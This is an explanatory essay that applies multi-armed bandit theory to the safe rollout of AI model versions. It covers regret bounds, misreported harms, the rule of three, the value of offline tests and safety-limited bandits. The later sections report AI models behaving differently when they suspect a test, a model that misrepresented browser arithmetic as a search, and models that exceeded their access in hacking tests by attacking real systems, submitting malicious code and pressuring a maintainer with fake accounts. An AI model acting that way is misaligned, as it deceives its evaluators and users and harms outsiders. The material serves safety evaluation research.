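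Dropping a version at its first harm is a poor rule if no version is harmless. Suppose the candidate harmed 1 user in 100,000, a fifth of the incumbent's rate. It would harm its first user after 100,000 sessions on average, and the operator would then return to the incumbent for the remaining 9.9 million. This would harm about 400 more people than keeping the candidate. The loss grows in proportion to n, so the rule is not consistent.

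When the supply of arms is unlimited, a player can use each arm until its first failure and then move to a new one. *Infinite Arms Bandit* (2018) cites a 1997 result that the regret of this rule is about n / ln n when the arms' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. That is hardly better than growth in proportion to n. Waiting for a second or a tenth failure before moving on does not improve the order of growth.

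### Misreported harms

The exception at zero also requires every report of harm to be true. If users sometimes blame a harmless session for an injury, even a perfectly safe version will get reports, so a single report doesn't prove that a version causes harm.

*Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) extended the Lai–Robbins bound to the case where the policy never receives the true outcome, only feedback that is wrong with known probabilities. One motive was privacy, since users may deliberately randomise their answers to a sensitive question. Another was advertising, where a missing click can mean a lack of interest or a lost data packet.

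For harms, let s be the probability that a harmful session leads to a report and f the probability that a harmless one does. A version with harm rate p then has a report rate of

f + (s − f) × p

Gajane and colleagues replace the divergence between the two true rates in the lower bound with the divergence between the inferior arm's report rate and the report rate that arm would have if it were as good as the best one. They also adapt KL-UCB and Thompson sampling, and prove that both attain the new bound for yes-or-no outcomes if the report rate always rises or always falls as the true rate rises. If reports are equally common after harmful and harmless sessions (s = f), no policy can tell the versions apart.

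The candidate causes 1 harm in 5,000 sessions. The table shows how many people it would harm according to the formula for 10 million sessions. The error rates are the same for both versions.

| Reports | The best version never harms | The incumbent harms 1 user in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | at most 1 | 25 |
| Nine in ten harms go unreported, no false alarms | at most 10 on average | 253 |
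| All harms reported, 1 false alarm per 10,000 harmless sessions | 25 | 56 |
| All harms reported, 1 false alarm per 1,000 harmless sessions | 172 | 315 |

If nine in ten harms go unreported but there are no false alarms, the first report still disproves a claim of perfect safety, but it comes after ten harms on average. In the other column, missed reports leave the ratio between the versions at four, so the operator still needs about 25 reports, and ten people are harmed for each one. Any false alarm rate above zero makes the divergence finite, so the bound again grows with the logarithm of the number of sessions. At 1 false alarm in 10,000 harmless sessions, the candidate draws only about three times as many reports as the version that never harms, and the number of harms the bound implies rises from one to 25.

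These figures assume that the operator knows the error rates. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes what happens in drug safety when they are unknown. Errors that occur at random and equally often in both groups usually make a difference look smaller than it is. Errors that are more common in one group can distort the comparison in either direction. For instance, patients under closer observation have more of their adverse events recorded. A new version of an assistant could likewise look worse than the old one because staff watch it more closely. It could also look better than it is. If the new version caused harm four times as often as the old one, but users reported its harms only a quarter as often, the two versions would have equal report rates, and more sessions would not reveal the difference.

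### Showing that a version is safe

The Lai–Robbins bound is about the harm done while comparing versions. An operator may instead want to know how many sessions without harm would show that a version is within the safety limit, a question with a simpler answer.

If a version harmed exactly 1 user in 10,000, the chance of no harm in m sessions would be 0.9999 to the power m, which falls to 5% after 29,956 sessions. So after about 30,000 harm-free sessions, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The 95% means that a version with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass this test only one time in twenty.

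The 95% upper limit after m clean trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small clinical studies. This is close to 3/m because ln 20 is almost 3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. It guards against reading "no events" as "no risk". *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits this point to Eypasch and colleagues, who in 1995 urged doctors to report an upper limit for complications that had not yet occurred.

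The rule of three has no ln n term because its 5% chance of error stays the same however many sessions follow. A policy with logarithmic regret needs a chance of error of around 1 in n. If the operator wanted only a 1 in 10 million chance of passing a version at the limit, the 3 would become ln n, or 16.1, and the test would need about 161,000 clean sessions.

Good versions often fail such a test. The incumbent harms half as many users as the limit allows, but it would complete 30,000 sessions without a harm only 22% of the time. A version that harmed 1 user in 100,000 would pass 74% of the time. A test that allows one harm needs about 47,000 sessions to give the same 95% confidence.

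Tests before release are usually much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the rule to eight widely used sets of test prompts for AI models. The largest contains 2,100 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 1 in 700. A model that gave harmful answers to 1 prompt in 10,000 would have an 81% chance of a clean result. But for harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, 299 prompts are enough to meet the 95% standard, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

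Kaur also compared the evidence from a clean run with that from a single harmful answer, using a 520-prompt test of whether a model's harm rate was 1 in 10,000 or half that. One harmful answer carried about 26 times as much evidence as a clean run. At a rate of 1 in 100, the clean run carried 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer, because a model with that rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers during the test.

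All these numbers are counts of independent trials. Test prompts often come in families written from one template, and a model that handles one prompt safely will probably handle the rest of its family safely too. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, each prompt counts as only about 0.29 of an independent trial, so the 30,000 trials would require roughly 102,000 prompts. Live sessions can have the same problem if a few heavy users account for many of them.

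*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero means little unless we know how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. If users report only one harm in ten, 30,000 sessions without a report put the rate of reported harm below 1 in 10,000, but the actual rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The operator would need about 300,000 sessions without a report to show that the version was within the limit.

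## What prior knowledge and offline tests can save

So far, we have assumed that the operator knows nothing about the candidate before its first live session. In practice, developers have experience with earlier versions and test new ones before release. Some kinds of prior knowledge remove the logarithm from the bound. Tests before release reduce the number of live sessions the bound requires, by an amount that depends on how closely the tests resemble live use.

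The proof of the bound compares the true world with an imagined one in which the inferior arm is best and only that arm's results differ. If the truly best arm's results differed too, every session with it would add evidence against the imagined world, and the operator would soon have more than ln n units of evidence without using the inferior arm at all. So the logarithmic bound holds only if there is a possible world in which the inferior arm is best and the truly best arm's results have the same distribution as they do now.

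### Two known rates in an unknown order

Suppose the operator knows that one version solves 90% of problems and the other 80%, but not which is which. In 1984, a year before their theorem, Lai and Robbins observed that regret in this situation can stay below a fixed level however long the trial lasts. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, give a simple policy that achieves this:

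1. Use each arm once.
2. If the arm with the higher average is above the midpoint of the two known rates (here 85%), use it.
3. Otherwise, use both arms once. Then go back to step 2.

They proved that the policy's regret is at most gap + 16/gap for every n. The first term accounts for the first use of the inferior arm. The second accounts for later uses, which happen when the inferior arm's average is above the midpoint, or when the best arm's average is below it and the policy uses both. After t uses of an arm, the chance that its average is on the wrong side of the midpoint is at most e^(−t × gap²/8). This bound shrinks by a constant factor with each use, so its sum over all t is at most 8/gap². Adding the sums for the two arms and multiplying by the gap gives 16/gap.

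The policy never has to recheck the other version, because if the one in use were really the 80% version, its own average would soon fall below 85%, revealing the mistake.

For gaps of 0.1, the bound is 160 unsolved problems, however long the trial runs. Yes-or-no results vary at most half as much as the theorem allows for, so the same argument gives a tighter bound of gap + 4/gap, or about 40. The Lai–Robbins formula gives 36 at 10 million sessions, so the tighter bound is lower than the formula only in trials of more than about 50 million sessions.

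No policy can improve on the order of 1/gap. Bubeck and colleagues considered a learner who sees the results of both arms in every round, and showed that in a long trial even this learner has a regret of at least 1/(4 × gap) under one of the two orderings. (This figure is for normally distributed results with a variance of 1.)

The simple policy also needs an accurate figure for the gap. If the operator knows only that the gap is at least ε and uses ε in its place, the guarantee weakens to the order of gap/ε². Assuming a gap of 0.01 when it is 0.1 makes the guarantee about a hundred times weaker. A second, randomised policy in the paper is less sensitive, and its guarantee weakens only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

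### Why a well-measured incumbent is not enough

The operator in the running example already knows the incumbent's harm rate. The incumbent is in fact the better version, so the operator knows the best rate but doesn't know that it is the best.

Bubeck and colleagues analysed a case of this kind. One arm always pays a known amount, and the other is either better or worse by a known gap. For every policy, regret in at least one of the two cases is no less than

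ln(n × gap² / 2) / (4 × gap)

The bound is again logarithmic, even though this operator knows more than most. The incumbent's results are the same in both cases, so going back to it gives the operator no evidence about which case is true. An operator who wrongly dropped a good candidate could find out only by trying it again.

Suppose the candidate harms either 1 user in 5,000 or 1 in 40,000, and the operator is certain it is one of the two. If the true rate is 1 in 5,000, the Lai–Robbins argument gives about 13 people harmed by the candidate over 10 million sessions, compared with 25 when any rate is possible. Over a billion sessions, the 13 becomes 17. Ruling out the rates in between roughly halves the number of people harmed, but that number still grows with the logarithm of the number of sessions.

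The difficulty arises only if the candidate is the less safe version. If it were the safer one, each session with it would be the right choice and would also provide new evidence, so the operator could keep testing it at no loss.

An operator with several new versions might know how good the best one is, perhaps from a published score, but not which one it is. Lai and Robbins showed in 1984 that knowing the best version's rate is enough to keep regret bounded for any fixed set of rates. But Bubeck and colleagues proved that no policy can keep regret on the order of 1/gap for every gap. For every policy and every n, some gap gives a regret of at least ln(n/139) / (2 × gap).

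### What the operator knows about each user

Operators often know something about a session before choosing a version, such as the topic or the length of the question. *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information*, by Goldenshluger and Zeevi, examines when such side information removes the logarithm. In their model, the learner sees a number X before each choice, and each arm's average result is a straight-line function of X with an unknown intercept and slope.

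Let X be −1 for a short question and +1 for a long one, with both equally common. The table gives average user scores in two possible worlds modeled on the two cases in their proof.

| | Short question | Long question |
|---|---|---|
| World 1, version A | 0 | 0 |
| World 1, version B | −1 | 1 |
| World 2, version A | 0 | 2 |
| World 2, version B | 1 | 1 |

In world 1, the best policy uses A for short questions and B for long ones, and gets average scores of 0 and 1. The same choices give the same averages in world 2, but there both are wrong. An operator can tell the two worlds apart only from sessions that would be mistakes in world 1. Goldenshluger and Zeevi proved that the number of wrong choices therefore grows at least in proportion to ln n in one of the two worlds. An operator who ignored the link between short and long questions and ran a separate trial for each would do equally well,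 up to a constant factor.

If questions came in many different lengths, the best policy would use each version at several values of X. Two points determine a line, so the results of the right choices would also show how each version would perform on questions it is not used for. Goldenshluger and Zeevi call this property "persistent excitation", a term from control engineering, and proved that the number of wrong choices cannot stay bounded without it.

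A candidate that is worse for every user fails this condition, because the best policy never uses it. A candidate that is safer for programming questions but more dangerous for medical ones may meet it. The operator can use that candidate for programming at no loss, but can learn its medical harm rate from those sessions only if a known rule connects that rate to its programming harm rate. Some methods for keeping every trial safe depend on the same kind of connection.

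### One offline session for one live session

Offline evidence is data gathered without exposing live users, such as simulated conversations. Suppose the operator has m representative offline sessions with the candidate, meaning that harm occurs as often in them as in live sessions.

In the proof of the bound, these sessions simply go at the start of the record. Each adds d(p, p*) units of evidence on average, where p is the candidate's harm rate and p* the incumbent's, exactly as a live session does. The total evidence is therefore (m + live uses) × d(p, p*). It still has to reach about ln n, so

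expected live uses ≥ about ln n / d(p, p*) − m

or zero if the right side is negative. Each representative offline session replaces one live session. The table shows how many people the candidate would harm in live use according to this formula, with 10 million live sessions and an incumbent that harms 1 user in 20,000.

| Candidate's harm rate relative to the incumbent's | No offline sessions | 100,000 offline sessions | 1 million offline sessions |
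|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 times | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 times | 83 | 73 | 0 |
| 1.5 times | 223 | 216 | 148 |

A zero means that the bound no longer requires live sessions with the candidate, though some policies may still cause harm. The zeros also depend on the horizon n. For the fourfold candidate, each tenfold increase in n requires another 18,000 sessions, offline or live. Offline sessions with the incumbent do not reduce the number of live sessions required, because the incumbent's results are the same in both worlds.

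The largest set that Kaur surveyed has 2,100 prompts. Even if they were perfectly representative, they would replace less than 2% of the live sessions that the bound requires for the fourfold candidate.

### When the tests differ from live use

Offline tests are rarely representative of live use. In *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, Cheung and Lyu (2024) studied what a learner can gain from offline data whose averages may differ from the live ones. They proved that, without a known limit on that difference, no policy can beat the ordinary UCB algorithm when the offline data are accurate and still match it when they are misleading.

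The proof uses two worlds with identical offline data, in which the second arm looks slightly worse than the first. The data are right in the first world, but in the second world the second arm is slightly better in live use. A policy that benefits from the data in the first world uses the second arm less often than UCB would, so it collects too little live evidence to detect that the second arm is better in the second world. Its regret there grows faster than the square root of n. More offline data would not help, because the result holds even if the learner is given the exact offline averages.

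This changes when there is a known limit, V, on the difference between an arm's offline and live averages. Cheung and Lyu propose a policy that calculates two optimistic estimates for each arm, one from live results only and one from pooled live and offline results, with an allowance for a bias of up to V. The policy uses the lower estimate, so it relies on live results alone when V is too large for the offline data to be useful.

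They also found that, for normally distributed results, m offline observations of an inferior arm replace about m × (1 − ω/gap)² live uses, where ω is V plus the amount by which the offline data overstate the arm's average result. If ω is larger than the gap, the offline observations replace no live uses. A lower bound of nearly the same form shows that no consistent policy can do much better.

The same reasoning applies to rare harms. To dismiss the candidate, the operator must rule out the possibility that it is as safe as the incumbent and the tests exaggerate its harm rate by V. Each offline session therefore counts as evidence against a rate of p* + V, which is closer than p* to the rate the operator observed. For the fourfold candidate, which harms 2 users in 10,000 in live use, this gives the following exchange rates.

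| Harms per 10,000 offline sessions | Largest possible bias (V), per 10,000 | Live sessions replaced by 1,000 offline sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 304 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 85 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 621 |
| 2 | 1.5 or more | 0 |

In the second and last rows, the tests are perfectly accurate, but they lose most or all of their value because the operator can't be sure of that. Biased tests help the operator drop a bad candidate sooner if they make it look worse than it is, but they help very little if they make it look better.

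### Forecasting rare behaviour before release

Developers of AI systems therefore have two problems with offline evidence: their tests are small, and they don't know V. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked on the first problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to a prompt, instead of recording whether it did. A model may comply with a harmful request only once in a thousand attempts, and a record of one attempt will usually miss this.

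Most of the risk comes from the few most dangerous prompts, so Jones and colleagues base their forecast on those. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the most dangerous prompt among, say, 90,000.

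They tested the method on 100,000 machine-written requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the single most dangerous request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A second experiment used 100,000 sets of developer instructions as prompts and had the model choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as acquiring power or resisting a shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average.

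By the rule of three, 900 yes-or-no tests with no positive results show only that a rate is below about 1 in 300. The forecasts extend to lower rates partly because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no answer, and partly because they assume that the line stays straight beyond the data. They also assume that test prompts and live prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study the case where these distributions differ, and they note that adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. The method therefore makes a small test more informative but does not limit V.

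OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has tried to reduce the bias itself. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last response and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replacements and, after release, in live conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the live counts, but the forecasts relied on a software change they had made after the release.

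OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average.

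The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and presents this to the user as a search. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, and the live rate was 35.2. The behaviour is fairly harmless, but an operator with the running example's limit of 10 in 100,000 would have approved the model based on the forecast, even though its live rate was more than three times the limit.

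If the operator assumed the bias was never larger than this 21-fold error, a forecast would have to be below 1 in 210,000 to guarantee a live rate of at most 1 in 10,000. But according to OpenAI, the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and live software, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that the largest error would otherwise have been a factor of about 2.5. A forecast of 1 in 25,000 would then be low enough, and that is well within the method's range.

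Replayed conversations mostly show what a model does in situations that have already come up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited use by staff. The existing tests had not captured these failures, and the company paused access while it built new tests.

### Models that recognise a test

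A test can also be biased if the model detects that it is being tested. A new drug works the same way in a trial as in ordinary use, but a language model may respond differently when its input looks like an evaluation. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of alignment tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In the tests behind its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test every time might still behave exactly as it would in live use.

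Anthropic's own tests come closer to measuring the effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company examined the model's internal activity and found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change. In Cheung and Lyu's terms, V is unknown, and without a limit on it the operator cannot safely count any of these sessions towards the ln n / d that the bound requires.

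Test results cannot be assumed to give a lower limit on live harm, because a model may behave worse when it suspects a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had attacked real people during a security test. In replications, it frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They nevertheless advise against dismissing such behaviour as a product of the test, partly because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

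Replaying real conversations seems to make tests harder for a model to recognize. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test, the model classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of replayed ones and almost 100% of those from traditional tests.

### When offline tests reach outsiders

The exchange rate assumes that offline sessions harm no one outside the test. This assumption was false for several tests of models' hacking abilities in 2026.

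Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The company found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later searched roughly 481 million, including many from other kinds of tests, and found no further cases of similar severity.

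AISI deliberately connected its test to the internet. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge by several models. In 10 of them, a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

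These tests were unusually dangerous because they involved hacking tasks and ran without the safeguards of released models, so their incident rates are a poor guide to the risk of a simulated conversation on medical advice. But offline sessions reduce total harm only if they harm fewer outsiders than the number of live users they protect. A perfectly representative session with the fourfold candidate replaces one live session, which would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of harming someone. If V is 0.5 per 10,000 and the tests are accurate, as in the second row of the bias table, an offline session replaces only 0.304 of a live one. Offline testing then does more harm than it prevents if more than about 1 offline session in 16,500 harms an outsider.

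## When breaches of the safety limit are penalised but allowed

So far, the candidate has had to compete with the incumbent on harm alone. Under a safety limit, it only has to keep its harm rate at or below τ, and its extra helpfulness then makes it the better version. Under the mildest kind of limit, the operator may breach it but incurs a penalty.

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, built a bandit problem on this idea. Each arm has an unknown average reward μ(a) and an unknown harm rate p(a), and the policy observes both a reward and a harm result after every use. The best permitted arm has the highest average reward, μ*, among the arms with harm rates at or below τ. The loss from one round with arm a is the larger of the lost reward and the excess over the limit:

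loss = max(μ* − μ(a), p(a) − τ)

Regret is the expected total of these losses. For the best permitted arm, the first term is zero and the second is zero or negative, so the loss is zero.

Suppose the incumbent solves 80% of users' problems and the candidate solves 90%. The candidate's lost reward is −0.1, which is a gain, and it exceeds the safety limit by 0.0001. The larger of these two terms is 0.0001, so each session with the candidate counts as a loss despite the higher reward. If the loss were the sum of the two terms, each session would count as a gain of 0.0999, and the policy with the lowest regret would always use the unsafe candidate. Taking the maximum also prevents the operator from offsetting unsafe sessions with safe ones, which a limit on the average would allow. Chen and colleagues had clinical trials in mind, where alternating between a useless placebo and an effective but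 harmful dose does not keep individual patients safe.

The measure has a weakness when harm is rare, because it puts reward and harm on the same scale. If the candidate were within the limit, each session with the incumbent would add 0.1 to the measure, a thousand times what a session with the unsafe candidate adds now. An operator who thinks harming a user is worse than leaving a problem unsolved would have to multiply the excess by a weight.

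Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan had already studied a similar problem in *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits* (2020). They measure the loss from choosing permitted arms that perform worse than the best one separately from the loss from choosing arms over the limit, without putting the two on a common scale.

### Optimism about reward and safety

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues is "doubly optimistic", because it gives each arm the benefit of the doubt on both reward and harm:

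1. Use every arm once.
2. Before each later round t, find the lowest harm rate that each arm's record does not rule out. For an arm with N uses and an observed harm rate h, this is the lowest q for which N × d(h, q) ≤ ln t.
3. Keep every arm for which this rate is at or below τ.
4. Among the arms kept, use the one with the highest plausible reward, calculated as in KL-UCB.
5. Add the reward and the harm result to that arm's record and go back to step 2.

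As with KL-UCB, the proofs use a larger threshold than ln t.

In the running example, the algorithm soon learns that the candidate is more helpful. It then uses the candidate in almost every session, rather than introducing it gradually, until the evidence of harm is strong enough to make it switch to the incumbent. If the observed rates match the true ones, this takes about 329,000 sessions, in which the candidate harms about 66 people. Because ln t keeps growing, the algorithm still returns to the candidate for another 88,000 or so of the remaining 9.7 million sessions.

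Thompson sampling can replace step 4, but a random draw does not work for the safety check in step 3. Suppose the best permitted arm has a harm rate exactly at the limit. No matter how often the arm has been tried, a harm rate drawn at random from its curve has a constant chance of falling above τ, so the policy keeps rejecting the arm and regret grows in proportion to n. Chen and colleagues instead compare a low percentile of the curve with τ, and they lower that percentile as t grows.

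### The bound with a safety limit

An arm can fail to be the best permitted one in two ways, and each use may provide evidence of both. The reward evidence is d(μ(a), μ*) if the arm's reward is below μ*, and zero otherwise. The harm evidence is d(p(a), τ) if the arm is over the limit, and zero otherwise. For yes-or-no rewards and harms that are independent of each other, Chen and colleagues proved that every consistent policy satisfies

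lim inf (expected uses of arm a) / ln n ≥ 1 / (reward evidence + harm evidence)

The proof uses the inequality of Garivier and colleagues with a new imagined world. In this world, the arm's reward rises to just above μ* if it was lower, its harm rate falls to τ if it was higher, and nothing else changes. This makes the arm the best permitted one, so the policy again needs about ln n units of evidence to tell the two worlds apart. The denominator is a sum because evidence from independent observations adds up.

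The candidate is more helpful than the incumbent, so its reward evidence is zero and only the harm evidence counts, at 0.0000386 units per session. Over 10 million sessions, the bound comes to about 417,000 sessions with the candidate and 83 people harmed. When the two versions were compared on harm alone, the figures were 127,000 and 25. They are higher here because the candidate's true harm rate is closer to the safety limit than to the incumbent's rate, which makes it harder to distinguish from the limit.

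A stricter limit would therefore make this candidate easier to reject. If the operator lowered τ to the incumbent's rate, the number of people harmed would fall back to 25. As long as the incumbent's rate is within the limit, it no longer affects the bound.

The doubly optimistic algorithm comes close to the bound. According to Theorem 1 of the paper, its expected uses of an arm grow no faster than ln n divided by the harm evidence or the reward evidence from each use, whichever is larger. The algorithm rejects an unsafe arm in step 3 once the arm's record contains about ln n units of harm evidence, and passes over a less rewarding arm in step 4 once the record contains about ln n units of reward evidence. It can also reject the best permitted arm by mistake, but the proof shows that this happens in at most about 18 of 10 million rounds on average.

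The upper and lower bounds agree for the candidate, because the larger of the two kinds of evidence equals their sum. For an arm that is both unsafe and less rewarding, the bounds can differ by a factor of up to two, because the algorithm checks reward and harm separately instead of adding the evidence.

Regret thus remains logarithmic when breaches carry a penalty. But any policy that learns well in every case must use an unsafe arm like the candidate on the order of ln n times. A heavier penalty does not change this number. Multiplying the excess by a thousand makes the penalty for each breach a thousand times as large, but a session with the candidate still provides the same amount of evidence.

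Unsafe arms are hardest to reject when they otherwise perform well. Kagrecha and colleagues call an arm a "deceiver" if it exceeds the limit but otherwise performs at least as well as the best permitted arm. The candidate here is more helpful than the incumbent, so the operator has to wait for harms before rejecting it. If it instead solved only 80% of problems and the incumbent 90%, the operator could reject it for unhelpfulness after about 363 sessions, with a 7% chance that it had harmed anyone by then.

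There may also be no version that meets the limit. Chen and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that a harmless fallback, such as a placebo, is always available. When every arm looks unsafe, the algorithm of Kagrecha and colleagues uses the one with the lowest plausible risk. At the end, it reports whether any arm seemed to meet the limit. If an arm does meet it, the chance that the algorithm wrongly reports that none does is at most 1/n. This chance can't be made very much smaller without more regret, because a policy that limits its losses can collect only limited evidence on the arms it rejects.

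### Candidates just above the limit

The table applies the bound to candidates that are more helpful than the incumbent but exceed the safety limit by different amounts. The horizon is again 10 million sessions. The last column is the regret, counted in people harmed beyond what the limit allows for that number of sessions.

| Candidate's harm rate relative to the limit | Sessions with the candidate | People harmed | Harms in excess of the limit |
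|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11,500 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 times | 63,000 | 25 | 19 |
| 2 times | 417,000 | 83 | 42 |
| 1.5 times | 1.49 million | 223 | 74 |
| 1.2 times | 8.58 million | 1,030 | 172 |

As in the classical problem, narrowing the gap reduces the evidence from each session faster than it reduces the loss per session, so halving a small gap roughly doubles the total excess.

This stops when the sessions run out. By the formula, a candidate 10% over the limit would need 33 million sessions, but there are only 10 million. If the operator served it in all of them, it would exceed the limit by 100 harms in total. The most damaging candidate is about 18% over the limit and causes about 185 excess harms. These last two figures are rough because the formula is unreliable at such short horizons.

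Chen and colleagues argue that regret is a better measure than the number of unsafe uses, because a gap too small to detect in practice can make that number very large while the excess harm stays moderate. Whether an operator may treat small breaches so leniently is disputed.

They also proved that, whatever the rates, regret over n sessions with K arms is at most √(28Kn ln n) plus much smaller terms. This guarantee is of little use when harm is rare. With two arms and 10 million sessions, the bound is about 95,000, whereas using the candidate in every session would exceed the limit by only 1,000 harms.

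### Simulated trials

In one simulation, Chen and colleagues compared their algorithm with two methods designed for limits on an average. The four arms had rewards of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 and harm rates of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the third arm is the best one allowed, and the fourth is unsafe but equally rewarding. Over 50,000 rounds, their algorithm used the unsafe arm about 550 times on average. The bound gives 537, so the asymptotic formula is accurate here. The other two methods used it at least 8,000 times.

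Those two methods look for the best mixture of arms, and there are far more mixtures than arms to explore. This case favoured them because the best mixture was the third arm alone. When Chen and colleagues lowered the third arm's reward to 0.5, an even mixture of the second and fourth arms matched its average reward and harm rate. The two methods then used the unsafe arm in a steady share of rounds. Their own standard allows this, because the mixture meets an average limit.

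Another simulation used results from a trial of secukinumab, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. *Enigma of IL-17 and Th17 Cells in Rheumatoid Arthritis* describes the trial, published in 2013, in which 237 patients received a placebo or one of four monthly doses. Chen and colleagues treated the reported rates as the true ones, set the limit on infections at 21%, and ran the simulation 500 times, with 50,000 rounds in each run. The last column below shows the number of uses that the lower bound implies.

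| Monthly dose | Response rate | Infection rate | Uses in 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 36.0% | 16.0% | 446 |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 25.9% | 264 |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 18.4% | best permitted dose |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 20.9% | more than 50,000 |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 29.3% | 566 |

The 300 mg dose is a deceiver because it is the most effective dose but is well over the safety limit. The 25 mg dose is both unsafe and less effective than the best safe dose, so evidence of either kind helps to rule it out. Infections alone would require 1,575 uses and the lower response rate alone 317, but together they require only 264. The bound for 150 mg exceeds the length of the trial because this dose is nearly as effective as 75 mg, and using it instead loses only 0.004 per round.

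In the simulations, the algorithm's regret and unsafe uses stayed well within the theoretical limits. Versions that used Thompson sampling for rewards did better than the one described above, and the best of these also used the low percentile for safety. Chen and colleagues note that these methods may have had an advantage because their assumptions closely matched the simulated data.

Lowering the limit from 21% to 19% makes the 150 mg dose unsafe by 1.9 percentage points and raises the total number of unsafe uses implied by the formula from under 900 to about 10,000, a fifth of the simulated patients. Chen and colleagues also ran this case and found more unsafe uses and slightly more regret. If the groups in the real trial were equal, each had only about 47 patients, far too few to tell whether a dose was within such a limit.

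### A setting instead of a few versions

These results assume a fixed list of arms. An operator may instead be adjusting a continuous setting, such as how readily an assistant answers medical questions. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) showed in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* that logarithmic bounds can fail in that case.

In their example, the setting x runs from 0 to 1. The average reward is x, the average harm is a × x with a unknown, and the limit on harm is 1/4. Suppose a is either (1 − κ)/2 or (1 + κ)/2 for some small κ. The best permitted setting brings average harm exactly to the limit, so it is a little above 1/2 in the first case and a little below 1/2 in the second. Because the observations are noisy, an operator needs about 1/κ² rounds to tell the cases apart. During those rounds, a cautious setting loses reward of order κ per round in the first case, and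 a bold one exceeds the limit by an amount of order κ per round in the second. The total lost reward or excess harm is therefore of order 1/κ, which is √n if κ is 1/√n.

So for every algorithm there is a problem in which either the lost reward or the total breach is at least of order √n. When the setting is continuous, the operator has to locate the limit ever more precisely, whereas a fixed list only requires deciding whether each arm is over the limit.

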